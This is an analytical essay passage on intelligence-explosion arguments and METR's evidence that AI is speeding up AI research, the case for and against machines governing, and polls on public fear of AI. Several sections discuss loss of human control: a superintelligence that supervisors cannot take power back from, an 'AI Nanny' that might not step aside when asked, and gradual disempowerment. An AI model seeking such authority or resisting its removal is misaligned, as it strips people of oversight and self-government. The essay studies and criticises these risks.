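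Bottlenecks could also limit growth. Thorstad explains that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Machines that write programs in seconds might still have to wait a year for people to build a power station.

Physical limits may also stop growth. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chips that do more work in the same space need more energy and get hotter.

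Last, Thorstad denies that intelligence grows as fast as the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

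The chess result is less damaging than it sounds, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against its original version by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. Chalmers recognized the general problem that one can almost certainly rescale a measure of intelligence that explodes into one that doesn't. But Thorstad is right that people who predict an explosion should say what they are measuring.

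His strongest arguments concern the examples that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on, such as Turing. Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so we can learn little from his success about what the fiftieth generation of designers will find. Many of his contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. It also isn't clear that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. As far as anyone can tell, Turing's machines could not design anything.

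Bostrom cited Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance was falling. He supposed that machines had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed about the same. Thorstad answers that capacity is not intelligence and that the effort grew. He takes the history of chips as evidence that recalcitrance was rising.

### More boats on the pond

Rising recalcitrance does not rule out an explosion, because the effort put into improving machine intelligence could grow faster than the difficulty of improving it.

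Thorstad's own figure for chips illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014 capacity doubled about 21 times, and by the end a doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start, so each doubling took about 15% more than the one before. The chips did not do the research, so companies had to hire people for it. If every doubling in capacity had also doubled the supply of research, each doubling would have taken only about 57% as long as the last. If the first had taken two years, an infinite series of doublings would have been over in less than five.

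That is a caricature, because twice as many researchers do not usually work twice as fast, and they still need laboratories and factories. But it shows that the dispute is about which rises faster, the difficulty of the next improvement or the supply of research. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last but only doubles the supply, each takes 50% longer than the one before, and growth fades. Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. He is right, but he also notes that many models used to argue for an explosion already include falling research productivity.

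AI might increase the supply of research very quickly. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the nonprofit Forethought Research, thinks the biggest innovations in AI may come from fewer than a hundred top researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he imagines a company that could run thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as one of them. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggested that progress might become two to twenty times as fast. Davidson thinks capabilities could grow a thousandfold within a year. These numbers are guesses, and the copies would all be competing for the same computers for their experiments.

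Defenders of an explosion also have a historical reply to the demand for extraordinary evidence. Over thousands of years the world economy has grown faster and faster, roughly hyperbolically, so they see the steady growth of the last few decades as the exception that needs explaining. The usual explanation for the acceleration is a loop like von Foerster's, in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. If machines could do research, the profits from new ideas would buy more machines, which would produce more ideas, and the loop would restart.

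This is a good reply, and it explains why the failure of the population curve need not reassure anyone. But the historical pattern is a weaker guide than its defenders claim. Estimates of output in the ancient world are largely guesswork, and if Yakovenko is right, population grew hyperbolically for about three centuries out of twelve thousand years.

A short burst could also matter. Even if one-tenth of the work stayed at the old speed, as in Thorstad's bottleneck, research could still go almost ten times as fast. Parliaments would then have three years to adapt to nearly thirty years of progress. Chalmers similarly thought that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

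Thorstad's objections are stronger against the fear that a single machine will leap so far ahead that nothing can oppose it. If growth is slower or stops sooner, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to learn. He is right that anyone who still predicts a catastrophe must then explain in more detail how the machines would cause it.

### AI at work on AI

As late as 2025, there was little direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. That year METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI tools on. The programmers thought the tools had saved them 20% of their time, but they took 19% longer with the tools, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust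 people's impressions of their own speed.

Measurements of the models themselves showed faster progress. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length had been doubling about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, put the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted straight lines and hyperbolas to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new invention can speed up progress once without a feedback loop, so this acceleration is weak evidence for an explosion.

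Evidence about the loop has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He concluded that each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

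The best evidence so far is a study of Anthropic's internal data that METR published on November 5. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company and examined models that nobody outside had used. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

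METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in that conclusion.

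The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and plans to have better security and closer monitoring in place by then. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's figure suggests that they have now reached it, or very nearly.

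Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists weaknesses that METR acknowledges in its own work. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

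In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true but the company's progress only doubled, AI would be speeding up only about half of the work. Even if AI did that half instantly, the overall pace would only slightly more than double while the other half stayed as slow as ever. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, so the calculation only illustrates Thorstad's bottleneck. But it fits what METR heard in its interviews, that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet make major contributions by itself. Earlier in the year, Anthropic wrote that its models still fell well short of people at choosing which goals were worth pursuing.

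If AI also takes over the other half of the work, choosing good problems, the bottleneck disappears and the pace could rise much further. If choosing good problems turns out to be much harder to automate than solving them, the pace may stay near its present level, with faster progress but no explosion. The mathematics of 2026 shows that machines can solve problems people choose for them, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have picked the right ones.

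Thorstad's complaint that the growth assumptions lacked evidence was fair when he made it. There is now decent evidence that AI usefully speeds up AI research. But for an explosion, the speed-up would also have to keep growing as the models improve, and METR has measured only one change of pace at one company.

### What the experts expect

Surveys of experts are mostly about when machines will match people, and they have a mixed record. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes some early ones. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect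 of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom conducted their own survey, asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Many of the respondents again came from the organisers' own conferences. To gauge the prospect of an explosion, the survey also asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, machines would soon greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited researchers who replied, the figures were 5% and 50%.

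The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting other events, said 2047.

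Experts in 2026 gave a later date than experts in 2013, despite much progress in between. The main reason is probably that the newer survey set a harder test. A system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. A machine might do most jobs as well as a typical person decades before it beats the best tax lawyers and opera critics.

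The panel has also predicted slower progress than has since occurred. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and this happened the next year. In the 2026 survey the experts predicted that by December models would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that already managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both misses are further reasons to think a mid-century forecast is too late, at least for work that is easy to check.

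These dates don't indicate how fast machines would improve afterwards. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems reached various levels of skill at AI research. The people who study this most closely still disagree about what such measurements would imply.

### What to measure

The value of k when machines do the research would settle the question. Researchers cannot calculate it from benchmark scores, because the units are arbitrary. A better measure is the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. When researchers halve that amount, efficiency has doubled, however intelligence is defined.

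A company could then record how long each halving takes while its staff and computers stay the same and its models do more of the work. If each halving comes sooner than the last, k is above zero and the explosion has begun. If each takes longer, Thorstad is right that improvements are getting harder to find faster than the models are adding research effort.

A company in a race could run a trial like METR's inside its own laboratories, even though it will not hold its computing power constant for an experiment. It would give research teams equal computing budgets, assign each team at random either the newest model or the previous one, compare their results after three months, and repeat the trial with the next model. If the proportionality thesis is right, each new model will add at least as much to the teams' progress, in percentage terms, as the last one did. Shrinking gains over several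 generations would be the first sign of the curve that stops at 2.7.

Some of the necessary data already exists. Anthropic gave METR its records of efficiency improvements, but the public version of the study leaves out most of the evidence METR relied on. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, and a regulator could address it by reviewing the figures confidentially.

One good measurement of k would not be enough, because k can change. A demographer who estimated it for the human population in 1960 would have found a value near 1, which would have accurately described the previous two centuries. Researchers would have to keep measuring k for as long as the growth lasted.

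## Should people let machines govern?

If machines become much better than people at working out what to do, somebody will propose putting them in charge of public affairs, and people might well agree. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer.

### The governing machine

Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948, a few weeks after it came out. Dubarle was a Dominican friar who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. The historian Mathieu Triclot calls the review the first account of the new science and a dystopia from the birth of computing (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010).

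In the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, Dubarle was struck that a machine could work out a shell's path in thirty seconds, before the shell landed, while a skilled person needed at least two days. Anti-aircraft guns already used devices that predicted the probable position of a pilot who knew he was under fire. So Dubarle asked whether a machine could also predict markets and public opinion. A *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would collect figures on production and trade, allow for average human psychology, and work out the best decision. He thought it might one day make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians, though he did not know whether this would be for good or ill.

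He treated politics as a game in von Neumann's sense, in which each player chooses moves based on what the others may do. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could, without violence, leave everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

Dubarle also saw a difficulty that is still serious. The rules of human games are incomplete and keep changing, partly because people react to each result. (Gallup's polls had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election.) He could think of only two conditions that would make people predictable enough. Most of them would have to be either so unaware that skilled players could exploit them or willing to leave the decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that would make Leviathan, the all-powerful state Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century, look like a pleasant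 joke.

Wiener quoted the review in a book for general readers, first published in 1950, and answered that the machine was nothing to fear, because it was far too crude to pursue purposes of its own. He worried instead that some people would use such machines to tighten their control over the rest, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought planners on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by applying game theory to their opponents. He added that people who leave a decision to a machine are still responsible for it.

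Wiener is still right about most of the software that governments use now. An official who buys a program to find benefit cheats has chosen whom it looks for. But his only reason for not fearing the machine itself was that it was crude, and that reason gets weaker every year. He also did not ask whether people should obey a machine that governed well.

### The case for obeying

The best argument that they should is an old one with machines put in the place of the wise. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. John Stuart Mill thought that everyone should have a vote but that educated people should have more than one. The American philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003) he takes the idea seriously, although he rejects it. Adapted to machines, the argument runs:

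1. Some public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. Machines can find the better decisions more reliably than people can, or soon will.
3. Whoever finds the better decisions more reliably ought to make them.
4. So machines ought to make public decisions.

The second premise already holds for some narrow tasks. The legal philosopher John Danaher, who is otherwise a critic, gives the example of tax evasion in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Tax offices are often short of staff, and their employees cannot see every connection between different sets of financial records. A program can search all the records without getting tired. In certain fields, researchers have known for decades that simple algorithms predict better than human experts.

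Machines might also be fairer. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions protect minorities because they leave less room for an official's hunches. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from members of the majority, who could rely on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher is more cautious, because programmers can build their own prejudices into a system when they translate a task into code. But a careful programmer can also look for such bias and reduce it, which is harder to do with a police officer.

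Aristotle had a good reply to Plato. Even the wisest citizen will usually decide better with the next wisest than alone, just as the top five students in a class would do better on a test together than the best student would alone. But Aristotle allowed an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing. He thought this person ought to rule and that it would be ridiculous for anyone else to claim authority over them. No human ruler has plausibly fitted this description, but a superintelligence would fit it almost by definition.

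### A minister without relatives

In September 2025, Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, named a computer program called Diella as his minister for public tenders. His reason was roughly that a program has no relatives bidding for contracts, and he promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption.

At the time, Diella was an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website, and it did not yet decide tenders. Rama said that ministries would hand these decisions over to it step by step. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its work.

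Even a program that did choose the winning bids would apply criteria written by officials, and a dishonest official could adjust them to favour a friend's company. That might still be an improvement, since written criteria leave a record, unlike most bribes. But the people who control the program would now face the temptation to cheat, as Wiener would have expected.

Many Europeans seem open to going further. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in eleven countries whether they would support cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51% said yes. Support reached 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but 69% of British respondents opposed the idea. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it. In a survey two years earlier, a quarter of Europeans had said they would rather let an AI make important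 decisions about running their country.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that people want machine government. The 2021 question combined two proposals, cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm, and the first is popular on its own. In 2020 about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament by more than a third. The question also didn't specify what the algorithm would try to achieve or who would own it. Someone who answers yes may mainly be expressing a low opinion of politicians.

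### What makes you boss?

Estlund's main objection is to the third premise. In 2006 he debated the economist Bryan Caplan, who trusted economists more than voters, on the website Cato Unbound. Estlund used the name "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to ruling, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct about the law gave people a right to impose it, we would have to settle whether Catholicism was true before we could say whether Catholics were entitled to rule everyone else.

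Estlund holds that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every point of view that is neither crazy nor vicious, even though many of those views will be mistaken. Doubting that educated people would rule more wisely therefore counts as an objection, while complaining that the plan gives too much power to the fairies does not. Estlund grants that education helps people to rule, but educated people may also share some bias that cancels the benefit. We know to check for the effects of race and class, but there may be other biases that nobody has thought of yet.

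This worry applies at least as well to machines. A few companies train the most capable models, and every copy of a model has the same faults. A citizen could reasonably suspect a fault that the company's tests have missed.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He thought Estlund's standard came very close to assuming that democracy is right. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too. He accepted that bosses can be legitimate, and denied only that knowing best is enough to make them so. Thomas Mulligan, another defender of epistocracy, argues that Estlund's objections are fatal to democracy and to every other plausible system.

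Mulligan has found a real problem, since many sane people object to majority rule. But it is more a problem for Estlund's general standard than for his point that knowing more than other people doesn't make someone their boss. For example, a passer-by who knows the way to the station has no right to drag a lost tourist there.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply Caplan praises in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, tries to avoid the fallacy. He argues that incompetence should disqualify people from power over others. This doesn't assume that knowledge entitles anyone to power. A defendant can object to a jury that slept through the evidence without believing that the cleverest person in the courtroom should decide the case. Brennan's argument may be a reason to take power away from careless voters or ministers, but not yet to give it to a machine.

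### Could people take it back?

An obvious way to make a machine's authority legitimate would be to vote for it. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates without consulting the public, and few people call that tyranny. Legislators can watch prices and change the law if a bank does badly.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation would break down with a superintelligence. Delegation works because those who delegate can judge the results and take the power back, but a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Rost thinks most theories of legitimate government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which nobody noticed because it had always been true.

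The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a standard that looks easier for a machine to meet. In his view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, as following a good doctor's advice helps them get well. People need not understand the authority's reasoning if its record is good, but as Rost points out, they must be able to judge that record for themselves. Viehoff adds in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps only if recognising good advice is easier than solving the problem alone, and that citizens who disagree about politics usually disagree about who the experts are.

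Raz's standard could justify letting a machine run a power grid or schedule hospital appointments long before it justified letting one decide how children should be taught, because the results of teaching are harder to check. Anyone can check a year of weather forecasts, but a programme to reform schools may take twenty years to show results, and even then people will argue about what would have happened without it.

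Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never uses it. A slave is therefore unfree even if his master is kind. By this standard, Banks's Minds dominate the citizens of the Culture however pleasant life there is, and any superintelligence that people could not effectively oppose would dominate them too.

Rost applies six conditions to rule by a superintelligence over certain matters only, and finds that it fails four. Good design might repair two of the failures, by limiting what the machine may decide and by ensuring that government could survive the machine's breakdown. Rost sees no such repair for the other two, the domination that worries Pettit and the lack of reasons that citizens can understand. The test is strict, because failing a single condition rules out a proposal, and Rost admits that existing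 courts and central banks do not satisfy all six perfectly.

Someone living under a corrupt government might reasonably accept a little domination in exchange for clean water, but the exchange is much riskier when people cannot reverse it. People who installed Goertzel's AI Nanny, for example, would have to hope that it would step aside when asked.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's worry applies even without a superintelligence or a machine that wants power. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. A tax office, for example, might use a program that picks out suspects only when an official asks, one that runs continuously and makes recommendations officials can overrule, or one that handles everything itself. Danaher thinks that even in the first two cases officials may have no real control, because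 the program can base its choices on patterns too complex for anyone to second-guess.

His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and kettles with kettles, so workers could guess where to look. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space, so a kettle may sit between a novel and a pair of shoes. This wastes less room and works faster, but nobody can find anything without the program. The workers know what the system is for but still have to go where it sends them.

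Danaher gives three reasons why governments cannot simply insist on programs that people understand. Companies and agencies keep many programs secret. Programs that learn from data often baffle even their designers. And each new program depends on many older ones, so understanding only the new one would not be enough.

Danaher says that a government that coerces its citizens must let them examine the grounds for the coercion, or it does not treat them as equals. He therefore thinks it is not enough for people to know roughly what a program does, for instance that it looks for likely tax cheats.

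Human review is the usual remedy. European Union law has included a version of it since 1995, when a directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made by automatic processing alone. But a reviewer cannot assess reasoning that no one can interpret. If the law allows only programs that specialists can interpret, ordinary citizens have to trust the specialists, and Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies again.

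Danaher also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain what the other programs are doing, but he doubts it would help. He uses chess as an example. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played better than either alone, but grandmasters did not make the best partners, because they were too inclined to overrule the computer when the way to win was to defer to it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. An AI assistant might likewise leave people better informed without giving them more control.

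The best reply to Danaher is that human government is opaque too. Few people could explain how their income tax rates were set, and a judge may not know that hunger is making her harsher. Danaher answers that we put up with this opacity but have no reason to make it worse. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports him on this point. It finds that rule by experts and decisions by AI both promise efficiency, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question.

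His first premise is probably too strong, though. A driver can contest a speeding fine without understanding radar, as long as she can see the record of the device's last test and put her case to someone who can cancel the fine. Governments could offer the same for most automated decisions about individuals, such as a refused benefit, even if nobody fully understood the program. This works less well for decisions that affect everyone. If a machine recommends a new pension system, there is no single error to appeal against, and a debate in parliament is of little use if no member can follow the reasons for the recommendation.

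### Clueless machines

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Dennett, 2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, which spreads because it is just plausible enough and ends with an enjoyable scare. He thought the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

Each step towards this makes sense by itself. It would be silly to do long sums on paper when a calculator is at hand, or to memorise a train timetable. If a program diagnoses patients more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who ignores it risks a lawsuit. Dennett thought people could safely hand over the drudgery of thinking as long as they did not overestimate how much the machines understood and kept their own skills. He doubted that people would manage either. They had been crediting machines with understanding since ELIZA, a simple conversation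 program from the 1960s.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, Hassani (2026) worries less about a singularity than about institutions that act as if one had already happened and leave important decisions to brittle systems.

Dennett was writing in 2015, and if incompetence were the only danger, the danger would have shrunk since then. But people tend to judge a machine's competence as a whole, and machines are still good at some tasks and bad at others. A minister who has read that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis may trust a model to decide which villages should lose their hospital, though the proof is very little evidence that a model can make that decision well.

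Dennett's warning about lost skills, by contrast, grows more serious as machines get better, because people don't practise what a machine does perfectly. A pilot who lands by hand twice a year is a poor replacement for an autopilot that fails in a storm, and a civil service that has not drafted a budget for a decade could not easily start again. Rost's question about taking power back would then be partly a practical one, since a parliament might keep the legal right to dismiss its machine but have nobody left who could do the work.

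### When institutions stop needing people

In all of these arguments, people decide whether to give a machine authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how they might lose control without ever making such a decision. It starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people.

A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and teach them to read. It also has a reason not to provoke a general strike, and it cannot put down a revolt if its soldiers refuse to shoot. If machines take over most work, and companies run by machines pay most of the tax, schools and clinics will cost the government money and bring it little in return. It may keep them open out of habit or kindness, but it will no longer lose much by neglecting them. If machines also do the policing, the government can put down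 a revolt without relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in business and culture. A company that doesn't need human workers or managers has fewer people who might object to what it does. Songs and news stories have to suit people as long as people make them, but machines can produce them in enormous numbers and learn to exploit human weaknesses. The changes also reinforce each other, because people who earn less have less political influence, and a government that needs them less is less likely to protect their earnings.

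People could hand control to machines even if no machine wanted power. Stock makes this point as a joke in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026). He imagines an AI of middling intelligence that plans to persuade people to build it power stations and chip factories, carry microphones everywhere, and give it control of their weapons, and then points out that people are already doing all of this.

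Retired people seem to be a counterexample. Nobody needs their labour, yet rich democracies treat them fairly well, because they vote and because their children would be angry if the government let them starve. So need is not the only thing that keeps institutions on people's side. But the government still needs the children, who work and pay tax. In Moravec's plan everyone is retired, so people would have only the vote to protect them.

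The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička published a detailed criticism of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in August 2026. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues have every change reinforce the next and leave out whatever might counteract it. In their account, people gradually lose power almost without resisting. Jedlička thinks this is implausible, since English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

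He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls Chinese companies, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. He thinks that the expectation of a singularity could cause an upheaval before any machine does, and he calls this a "social singularity". If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may prevent it.

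Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but his examples are weaker evidence against the mechanism than he supposes. The Hollywood strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. The machine-breakers had less of it, and Jedlička admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. A revolt can also make things worse, since a government that survives one may tighten its control for decades. So resistance could well change the outcome, but it is much more likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

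National differences are a better argument, although competition may reduce them. A country that keeps people in its offices and factories while its neighbours automate may fall behind, and its leaders will then be under pressure to automate too. The strength of that pressure depends on how much better the machines are. Voters may not care if a department with human staff is 5% slower, but they probably will if it takes a year to do what a machine does in an afternoon.

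In a November 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence and urged the industry to stop assuming that one is inevitable. He wanted technology to give everyone more power over their own lives, and thought this would probably require companies to leave the "default path".

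Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the danger from superintelligence and said the risk was "the technofascists", which is close to the answer Wiener gave Dubarle.

Wang also did not say what would count as a handover. Hardly anyone favours one, but a government could still reach it gradually, by approving a better program for tax audits this year and one for hospital budgets the next. To prevent that, a country would have to reserve some decisions for people, even when a machine would decide slightly better, and pay to keep enough people trained to make them.

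## What the public fears and hopes

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed, and 8% too slowly.

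At least six organisations polled Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, all after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news of Amodei's call, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.

### Concern, risk and likelihood

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

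Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults on behalf of Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults about a list of dangers. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

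One person could give all three of these answers. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone might well be concerned and call the risk moderate rather than high. "Concerned" is especially hard to interpret because it depends on both how likely people think something is and how bad it would be. Homeowners, for example, worry about fire, though few expect their house to burn down.

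Results vary just as much when polls ask whether something is likely, though that question should be clearer. In late October 2025, YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct.

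The wording probably explains much of the difference, since it is hard to believe that this fear halved in seven months while opinion of AI was generally getting worse. AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining what people value in human life, but extinction means that everyone dies. Pollsters can also add a condition to a question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect proper safeguards could agree with that.

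Headlines tend to leave out these distinctions. Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) is about the Politico poll, whose 63% figure includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate. In a YouGov (2026) poll that spring, 1,099 citizens could choose any number of words for their feelings about AI. "Cautious" was chosen by 54% and "concerned" by 47%, but "scared" by only 23%.

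### Has the fear grown?

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. The figure was 43% that November. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and by April 2026 the figure was 45%. Samples of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of around four points, so most of these movements could be due to chance.

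In those three years, AI went from writing passable essays to doing a skilled worker's tasks, yet about as many people feared extinction from AI at the end as at the beginning. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

Quinnipiac's 73% is hard to compare with YouGov's 45% because Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is much weaker than YouGov's "will cause the end". It also doesn't establish a trend, since this was apparently the first time Quinnipiac had asked about human survival. High figures go back to at least May 2023, when 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, as The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported.

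Pollsters asked some broader questions both before and after the warnings, and the answers barely changed. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September it was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August, a difference that could be due to chance.

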